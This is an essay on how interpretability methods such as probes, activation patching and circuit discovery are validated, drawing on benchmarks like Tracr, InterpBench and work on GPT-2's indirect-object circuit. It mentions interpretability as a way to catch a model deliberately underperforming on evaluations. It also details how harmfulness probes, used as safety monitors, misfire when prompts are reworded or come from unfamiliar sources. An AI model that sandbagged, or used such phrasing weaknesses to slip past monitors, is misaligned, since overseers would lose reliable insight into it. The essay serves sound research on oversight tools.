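# How interpretability methods are validated, and when trust in one method can rest on others

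## What it means to validate an interpretability method

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training doesn't produce a description of what the weights do. An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained network and returns a claim about its internal workings, called an interpretation. For example, an interpretation might be that one part of the network copies names from earlier in a sentence.

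Validating an interpretability method means finding out how far its interpretations can be trusted. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes the hope that examining a model's internals will reveal things that external tests may miss, such as a model deliberately underperforming during evaluation. A method that gave false reassurance would be of little use for this purpose.

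### The parts of a network and the tools for examining them

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Activations change with each input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. The components of a layer are its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each token separately. Individual neurons in the multilayer perceptron also count as components.

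Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of the word. A feature can be a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, or the thing inside the network that represents that property, often a direction in activation space. If we treat a list of activations as a point in a space with one dimension per number, a direction is a particular weighted mix of those numbers. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out some behaviour. In one well-known example, two attention heads together continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

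Four tools come up often. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item matches one feature. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying an activation from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information about the country. The test can't detect information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer is a city.

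### Validating a claim and validating a method

Suppose a researcher uses patching and concludes that a certain attention head copies names. Validating this interpretation means testing whether it predicts what the network does. For example, removing the head should impair name-copying but not arithmetic. Validating patching itself means finding out how often the conclusions drawn from it are correct, and for which networks and behaviours.

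One confirmed result is weak evidence about the method that produced it, because poor methods are sometimes right and good ones sometimes fail. The evidence is weaker still if the researcher picked the result because it looked good. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list such cherry-picking among the field's standing problems. They propose scoring methods on several criteria: whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it, how much of the behaviour the method accounts for, whether its results survive a change of random seed, whether the components it names are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. A method's general record matters most when nobody can check a particular claim directly, as is usually the case with claims about hidden intentions in a large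 model.

That record is thin so far. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In its ratings, none of four method families (sparse autoencoders, attention maps, probes, and networks that reach their answers through human-labelled concepts) meets all three standards. The paper gives no scoring procedure for these ratings.

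One way a method can fail is by giving a false alarm, which is a report of structure that is not there. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites work in which sparse autoencoders, and maps of which parts of an input mattered most, gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks with random weights.

A miss is the opposite error, in which a method fails to detect structure that is there. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that when a simple probe fails to find a property, this shows only that a linear classifier (one that takes a weighted sum of the activations) cannot read the property where the researcher looked. The property may be in another layer, or in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

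A method can also identify a neuron that matters but describe it wrongly. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, with training data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron drives the choice of the masculine article "el". The neuron could be detecting doctors or men, since both descriptions fit every training example. If it detects doctors, the model is assigning gender by profession, whereas if it detects men, the model is only following Spanish grammar. Ablating the neuron would change the article in either case, so an intervention can confirm that a neuron affects the output without showing that its description is correct. Distinguishing the two descriptions requires a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse, and the training data contains neither.

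### An invented example: the harmful-request probe

Suppose a researcher collects several thousand chatbot requests, half labelled harmful and half harmless, and records the model's activations at a middle layer for each one. She trains a linear probe on the activations from most of the requests. The probe computes a score w · h + b from an activation vector h, using weights w and a constant b learned in training, and classifies the request as harmful if the score is above zero. It classifies 95% of the held-out requests correctly, and she concludes that the model represents harmfulness at that layer. However, the same accuracy is compatible with three different situations.

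**The network uses the property.** Later layers use the information to compute the output, perhaps a refusal. If so, changing the activations along the probe's direction should change what the model does. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports evidence of this kind. Because a model normally refuses harmful requests, a direction for "harmful" and a direction for "refuse" would usually have much the same effect. The paper distinguishes them with a task that reverses the usual replies, so that a harmful instruction calls for "Certainly" and a harmless one for "No". Pushing harmful instructions backwards along the harmfulness direction produced "No", the task's reply to harmless instructions. For harmless instructions, a push along the refusal direction generally left "No" in place, while a push along the harmfulness direction shifted the model towards treating them as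 harmful. This is good evidence that the models in that experiment use the harmfulness direction.

**The network encodes the property but doesn't use it.** Activations carry a great deal of information about the text, and *Excess Separability* notes that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input. Such a probe would find harmfulness even if the network had never computed it. Restricting the probe to a weighted sum makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Elazar and colleagues showed experimentally in 2021 that a network can encode a property without using it. They erased properties from a network's activations and measured the damage to its behaviour. According to the summary of this work in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), a probe's accuracy did not correlate with the property's importance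 to the task.

**The probe learned a quirk of its training set.** Harmful and harmless requests usually come from different collections, which differ in phrasing as well as in harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes of this sort on seven language models. Accuracy was above 98% on requests from familiar collections. On harmful requests from two unfamiliar collections, it never exceeded 44% and was close to zero for some models. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences, with no access to the network, did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

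In the most telling experiment, the researchers replaced the dangerous content of harmful requests with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded the same innocent requests, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly, so the classifications evidently depended heavily on phrasing.

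The networks may still represent harm, since the experiment shows only what those probes learned from those data. A direction that tracks harm itself may exist alongside the one they found. Other evidence is also mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with text-only classifiers on a test set rich in harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728 and the probes 0.878 to 0.931, so the probes had picked up something beyond the vocabulary. On prompts by other authors, their lead shrank to as little as 0.03 for one model. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

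Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss refusal, which is closely related to the invented case. Accurately predicting refusal from a layer's activations supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention supports the stronger claim that changing the layer changes refusal under the conditions of the test. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against a new kind of attack. By that standard, the researcher in the invented case can use her 95% result to claim only that harmfulness, or something correlated with it in her data, is decodable at the middle layer.

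### Why a trained network has no answer key

Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight exactly and rerun any computation as often as they like. The weights completely specify what the network computes, but they don't label any part of it as representing a concept such as "harmful". An interpretability method has to supply the concept, decide which parts of the network to group together, and define what counts as a match, and these steps need checking. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It computed the sums using a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

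Researchers disagree about whether a network has a single correct explanation. Williams and colleagues doubt it. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules without asking which description is the true one, and Williams and colleagues likewise see each way of dividing up a network as a tool that is better or worse for a given purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) denies that there is one correct explanation, but adds that once a researcher has fixed the task and the range of candidate explanations, the system determines which candidate is best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined.

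The dispute matters less for validation than one might expect. If a claim implies that removing a certain head will stop the network from copying names, and the copying continues, the claim is wrong on any of these views. Pluralists do give up the hope of a single, complete set of correct answers against which to check every method. But even someone who believes such a set exists faces non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Further kinds of test rule out some explanations but may still leave more than one.

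### Where checks come from, and the regress

Without an answer key, researchers check interpretability methods in three ways. They can compare a method's results with ground truth, meaning a correct answer they know independently of the method, for example because they planted the mechanism in the network themselves. They can use prior knowledge of models and test whether a new method rediscovers what earlier work found in a trained network. They can also use other tools, for example by ablating the direction that a probe found.

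Each of these kinds of evidence depends on a further assumption or method. Success on a purpose-built network supports a method's use on an ordinary one only if the two networks are similar in the relevant ways. Earlier findings about trained models depend on the methods that produced them. Sharkey and colleagues observe that many attempts at validation simply apply a different description method from the one that produced the hypothesis, and the second method has faults of its own. For example, ablation can push a network into states that it never reaches in normal use, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

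The metrics used to score explanations can also be unreliable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examined metrics for grading written explanations of single neurons. Many common ones gave the same score even after massive changes to the labels marking which inputs contain the concept, so a researcher who relied on one of them could have accepted a badly wrong explanation. Exposing this fault took another test, which rests on the very reasonable assumption that a sound metric's score must change when the labels change.

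A check on one method relies on another method, which needs its own check, and this regress has no obvious end. In the invented case, ablation might support the probe, but then ablation would also need to be validated.

Philosophers face the same problem in the theory of knowledge, and two of their answers apply to interpretability. Foundationalists hold that justification must end in beliefs that are not justified by other beliefs. In interpretability, the natural candidates for that role are mechanisms that someone built by hand and direct observations of a network's arithmetic.

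Pragmatists hold that inquiry always starts from working beliefs, which people revise when they meet a real reason for doubt. On their view, evidence that ablation gives misleading results on the kind of network being studied is a reason to distrust it, but the mere possibility of such results is not.

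## Tests on networks built to contain a known mechanism

The most direct way to get ground truth is to build a network that carries out a chosen algorithm, run an interpretability method on it, and check whether the method's answer is correct. But the networks people want to understand were not built this way.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to what transformer layers can do. One kind of operation changes the value at each position separately, like a multilayer perceptron. Another selects a set of positions and averages a value over them, like an attention head.

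Their main example computes, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over those positions. For the input "x a c x", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

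Tracr compiles this program in six steps. It first builds a graph with a node for each operation. It then works out which values each node can take, which is feasible because the vocabulary and sequence length are limited. Next, it translates the nodes into blocks of hand-designed weights. `is_x` becomes a perceptron, and the other two lines become an attention head that computes an average by attending equally to the selected positions. Tracr then assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the blocks it depends on. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices.

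The finished network keeps 14 numbers per token. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. A circuit-discovery method should pick out one perceptron and one attention head, because the other two layers do nothing.

A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting structure that trained networks mostly lack. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, which is called superposition.

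Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more natural by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The x-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means identical direction). It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate slot for each possible position. Training even one matrix therefore meant that the known mechanism no longer described the network exactly.

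### Training a network to follow a program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) sets the network's weights by gradient descent, using a training objective that enforces the known algorithm. It builds on interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022.

An interchange intervention runs a system on one input, the base, while giving one internal variable the value it would have on another input, the source. In a network, this is called activation patching. The same swap is possible in a program, where the expected result can be calculated. Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x x a". Putting the source's marks (0, 1, 1, 0) into the x-counting program changes its output on the base to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. If a perceptron in the network computes the marks, then patching in its activations from the source run should produce the same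 four numbers.

The training procedure turns this requirement into a loss. It runs the program on the base input, but with one variable set to the value it takes on the source input. It also runs the network on the base input, with the component assigned to that variable set to its value on the source input. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs. Training on many pairs of inputs pushes each component towards its assigned role.

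The original procedure never intervenes on components without an assigned role, so these can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues added a "strictness" loss, which replaces such a component's activation on the base input with its activation on the source input and penalises the network if its answer changes. Another loss rewards correct answers without interventions. They trained their 16 main networks until swapping components with a role and swapping those without one both gave the right result every time on validation data.

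InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, 85 that follow Tracr programs and one that follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the book to" with "Ann". By the measures Gupta and colleagues tried, the networks resemble ordinarily trained ones more closely than compiled networks do. On the x-counting task, the KL divergence between the network's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr network (zero would mean identical distributions).

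The planted circuit also needs to be checked with further interventions. Replacing the activation of a component outside the circuit with its value on another input, or with its average, had almost no effect on the output. Replacing it with zero (zero ablation) sometimes had a large effect. In a network that tracks opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not describe the networks entirely accurately, but point out that zero ablation has a reputation for being unreliable.

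Replacing all the outside components with their averages at once did more damage to some networks. None of the x-counting network's answers were then within 0.05 of the correct fraction, though 84% were within 0.25. The damage may come from the unfamiliar states that ablation can cause, especially when so many components are replaced together. When the researchers trained further networks, they patched about half of the outside components at a time to make them less likely to compensate for one another.

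### Scoring a method against the planted circuit

A circuit-discovery method usually scores every edge, or connection between two components, by its importance to the task. The planted circuit determines which edges should score highly. The standard measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random edge from the planted circuit outscores a random edge from outside it. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

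Gupta and colleagues compared several methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC removes edges one at a time, restoring any whose removal changes the output enough. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that switches off as many components or edges as possible while preserving the behaviour. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each edge using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes. A refined version with integrated gradients averages several such estimates.

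A randomly drawn ACDC score had a 0.91 probability of beating a randomly drawn score from plain edge attribution patching. The probability was 0.74 against subnetwork probing on components and 0.54 against the version of subnetwork probing that masks edges. The difference between ACDC and integrated gradients was not statistically significant. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, did not show a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

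However, the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the swaps worked perfectly. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, so some of ACDC's lead may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained another network of this type with a planted circuit for indirect object identification. They also ran the methods on GPT-2 Small, an ordinary language model whose true circuit nobody knows for certain. For GPT-2 Small, they measured how much the discovered circuits' behaviour differed from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is the best score.

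| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
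| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Surprisingly, exact patching (last row) did worse than random scores on the planted circuit, even though it measures what the gradient methods only estimate and gave the best result on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is so slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. The scores in the planted column come from a single small network, so they aren't enough to rank methods that differ by a few hundredths.

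### Explaining components as well as finding them

Finding a circuit doesn't show what each of its parts does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark for explaining those parts, AgenticInterpBench. It uses 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components in total. They traced each component back to the line of the program it implements, gave it one of five role labels and wrote a short description of what it does. In the x-counting network, for example, the perceptron is labelled an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator".

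The agent receives the circuit's location and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes and runs code to observe the activations, proposes a hypothesis, and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. It then assigns the labels and states the whole circuit's task. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade counts. These grades agreed substantially with human ratings on a sample of 17 components.

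Planted circuits make it harder for an agent to pass a test by recalling published work. An agent that correctly explains a famous circuit in GPT-2 may be repeating a paper from its training data, in which case its answer is no evidence that it can analyse a network. Khan and colleagues left out indirect object identification for this reason. The remaining circuits implement small, varied programs, and no literature explains them component by component. The programs and the benchmark are public, so later models may train on them, which could weaken this protection.

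The table gives the results, along with those of a follow-up on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
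| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components share one label and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. Identifying the task doesn't always require looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed workflow. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded the network.

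The Llama study used a circuit that adds three numbers. Khan and colleagues worked out reference answers for its ten components through targeted interventions, so these answers are less certain than those for planted circuits. Gemini's written explanations were the best on the planted circuits, but it got seven of the ten Llama components wrong. Its usual mistake was to treat a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activations correlated with it. The Llama circuit contained several components that looked important but had little effect when patched. Agents have less opportunity to make this mistake on the planted benchmark, where they see only components that belong to the circuit. Ten components in one model are too few to rank the agents, but the reversal is large enough to cast doubt on whether planted scores predict performance on language models.

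### Other kinds of known answer

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder on planted features. They choose some directions, create artificial activations by adding a few of them together at a time, and count how many of the directions the autoencoder recovers. But data made this way has the structure that sparse autoencoders assume. A good score shows that the autoencoder works when the assumption holds, but doesn't show whether it holds in a language model. Networks with planted circuits would be a harder test, but Gupta and colleagues did not try it, because each of their networks performs a single task and has too few features.

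FIND, a benchmark that Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, tests tools that write descriptions of neurons and other components. The tool queries a function with inputs of its choice and then describes what the function does. Because the tool has access only to inputs and outputs, success shows that it can summarise a function's behaviour but not that it can identify the mechanism that produces it.

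Sometimes the rules of a task determine which inputs should matter, so researchers don't have to plant a known answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the plural verb depends on "keys", so an attribution method, which scores each input token by its importance to the output, should rank "keys" near the top. Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, used such sentences to examine whether the choice of test set changes which of two attribution methods performs better. One method uses the size of the gradient at each token, and the other multiplies the gradient by the token's own values and sums the result.

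Her first test set was BLiMP, a standard collection whose sentences are grammatical but often nonsensical. The three models she studied gave these sentences very low probabilities, so a method's performance on them might not reflect normal use. She therefore had each model generate more natural sentences and marked the relevant words by hand. She measured the fraction of the preceding tokens that a user must go through, from highest score to lowest, before reaching a relevant one.

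For each model, both test sets gave the same result. Gradient size did better than the other method for Llama 2 and Mistral, while neither method was convincingly better than random order for OLMo. For Llama 2, gradient size was well ahead on BLiMP, scoring 0.35 against 0.54 (lower is better), but only narrowly ahead on the natural sentences, at 0.34 against 0.35. The model mattered more than the naturalness of the sentences, so Serrano recommends testing attribution methods on the model one intends to explain. She leaves open whether the result holds for other models or other points of grammar.

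### Realism or a reliable answer key

The compressed sorting network and the InterpBench networks show why it is hard to plant a known mechanism in a realistic network. Researchers who train a network realistically can't be sure it learned the intended algorithm, but forcing it to follow that algorithm may make it unlike networks produced by ordinary training.

Another worry is that a language model may rely on algorithms people don't yet understand, whereas someone had to understand the planted algorithm to write it. Circuits in language models often raise or lower the probability of particular words, which RASP can't express. Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, while a language model's components may take part in many.

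The best reply is that researchers can make test networks more realistic by degrees. Someone who tries to validate a method directly on a language model has to consider every way the method might go wrong. With a planted mechanism, the main remaining question is whether the test network resembles the target in the respects that matter to the method. Researchers can investigate that by putting several circuits into one network, planting mechanisms in directions instead of whole attention heads, or forcing features into superposition, and then checking whether the method still scores well. I find this reply convincing as a case for building better test networks, but a high score on the present ones still isn't enough to validate a method, since a method tuned to InterpBench could be exploiting its peculiarities.

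### What passing and failing license

Passing such a test shows that a method can recover a certain kind of mechanism from a small network that contains it. These tests also help catch obvious errors in a method's code. Lindner and colleagues advise treating evaluations on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

Failing these tests looks more decisive than passing them, but a method that fails might still work on real networks. Lindner and colleagues observe that some methods might depend on features that real networks have and compiled ones lack. Edge attribution patching may be one of them, given the unusually small gradients in InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't recover the circuits in InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models, which is too strong as a general rule.

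A failure shows that the method can go wrong on a transformer, and anyone who wants to use it elsewhere has to explain why their target is different. Such explanations are often testable. If small gradients caused the failure, the method should work on comparable networks trained with ordinary gradients. If it still fails on those networks, small gradients can't excuse the original failure.

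## Tests against earlier findings about trained models

Researchers can test a method on a model that wasn't built for testing by picking a behaviour that earlier work has explained and checking whether the method gives the same explanation. A match supports the method only if the earlier explanation is right, and it is weaker evidence if the method repeats the procedure that produced that explanation.

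The usual test case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the indirect-object task partly to allow comparison with existing work on the circuit. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a library of 13 circuit-discovery algorithms, seven of which they have validated only on this task in GPT-2.

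### Finding the indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

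"Interpretability in the Wild" introduced path patching to find the attention heads responsible for indirect object identification. Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes directly to another. The replacement activations came from prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but repeat no name, so they have no right answer. A large fall in the logit difference meant that the patched route mattered.

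Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three late heads directly raised the score of the right name. These heads mostly attended to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to, so the researchers called them name movers. To check the copying without patching, they passed names through each head's weights as if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other late heads lowered the score of the name they attended to.

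Next, they looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four. Patching these four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads rely on earlier heads that act at the second "John" and signal that the name has already occurred. Some of these earlier heads attend directly to the first "John". Others attend to the word after it, where further heads have recorded the preceding word.

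Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, for a total of 26 heads. They interpret the circuit as finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their averages on three-name prompts, and 87% of the logit difference remained, although harder tests of the same kind exposed gaps. They also predicted from their interpretation that if the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.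 With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Scoring ACDC by what it rediscovers

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) set out to automate the search for the connections that matter, which is the slowest part of such studies. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works from the output towards the input. At each connection, or edge, it substitutes the value that the edge would carry on a corrupted prompt, such as one with three names. It then measures the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. If the substitution increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

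Conmy and colleagues used five known circuits as the correct answers in their tests. Two were Tracr programs, including the x-counting program. Researchers had worked out the other three by hand: the indirect-object circuit, a GPT-2 circuit that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and a circuit in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions.

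Some runs matched the hand-found circuits well. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All of them belonged to the hand-found circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. In one run on the indirect-object task, ACDC kept nine heads, which were together sufficient for the task and were all among the 26 heads in the hand-found circuit.

Because the result depends on the threshold, Conmy and colleagues also tried many thresholds and computed an AUROC for ACDC, subnetwork probing, and head importance scoring, which ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. They treated the edges in the hand-found circuit as the ones to find. The table shows the scores on the indirect-object circuit. They interpolated pessimistically between the settings they tried, which may explain the scores below 0.5.

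| Replacement value | Measure of damage | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a three-name prompt | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| From a three-name prompt | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zero | Logit difference | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC was best only in the top row, the setting Conmy and colleagues used for their main results. In that setting, it also came first on the other two circuits found by hand, with 0.982 on the Python task and 0.853 on the year task. They acknowledge that ACDC is not robust to such choices of setting.

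They also doubt the hand-found circuits used as answer keys, which they expect to include some edges that do nothing and omit some that matter. Their version of the indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges because they joined every head in one class to every head in the classes connected to it. With a low threshold, ACDC kept several heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented. The scoring counts these heads as mistakes, even if they are parts of the mechanism that the original researchers missed.

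Testing a method against an earlier finding can penalise a better answer, as the Python circuit shows. The circuit originally tested was a set of eight heads with all their connections, 464 edges in total. One ACDC circuit had only 258 edges, yet its predictions were closer to the full model's (a KL divergence of 0.33, compared with 0.83).

### An answer key made with the same tools

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by patching in activations from three-name prompts, and ACDC prunes edges the same way. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe ACDC as an automated extension of the earlier approach. A high score therefore shows that ACDC can reproduce what skilled researchers got from this procedure, with far less labour. That was ACDC's purpose, but the score gives little support to the procedure itself. Patching can't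 detect a component that carries only information shared by the two prompts, so both circuits would omit it, and the omission would count as a success in the score.

The same problem makes low scores hard to interpret. ACDC's score fell from 0.869 to 0.539 when it replaced activations with zeros instead of activations from three-name prompts. Comparing the results with the hand-found circuit can't show whether zero ablation is a worse technique or scored lower because researchers found that circuit using other replacement values.

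ACDC recovered the circuits in both Tracr networks perfectly when it replaced edge values with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues explain that in the x-counting network, the edge from the input to the attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input of a given length. Replacing its value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes the position information. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuits as the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under replacement from other inputs, and adapted subnetwork probing and head importance scoring to work on edges as ACDC does, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

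So even when researchers have the program, the correct list of edges depends on what they mean by removing an edge. The disputed edge belongs in the circuit only if keeping track of positions is part of the task rather than a background condition.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the indirect-object circuit makes a related criticism. Because researchers used patching both to find the circuit and to evaluate it, the paper calls the result confirmation, not corroboration by an independent method. The test of the name movers' weights and the prompts that repeat "Mary" do provide evidence from outside patching, but only for two particular claims, that certain heads copy names and that the model relies on repetition. They don't show that the full list of heads is right, let alone the 1,041 edges.

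### Later doubts about the indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues also retested the circuit while varying details of the ablation, which they found had been combined differently in each of seven earlier studies. Removing individual edges instead of whole heads raised the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered. Taking replacement values from single prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' actual hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, recovered a median of well over 100% of the logit difference, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

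Averages also hid large differences between prompts, some of which gave scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who had started with another kind of ablation might have found a different circuit and therefore inferred a different algorithm.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) revisits prompts that repeat "Mary". If the circuit discards repeated names, it should fail on these prompts, because both names are repeated. The paper measures the logit difference for the full model and for the circuit with all other activations replaced by their averages.

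| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure. In the full model, information about both repeated names can reach the heads that detect repetition. In the isolated circuit, only information from the second "John" can reach them, because the test replaces the other routes with averages. The circuit can therefore suppress only "John", which is the wrong answer in all these prompts. This effect could not appear with the original prompts, because "John" was the only repeated name in them.

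The list of heads held up better than the three-step algorithm. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads, plus extra connections from the added words. A method that picks out those heads therefore agrees with the part of the earlier finding that held up better.
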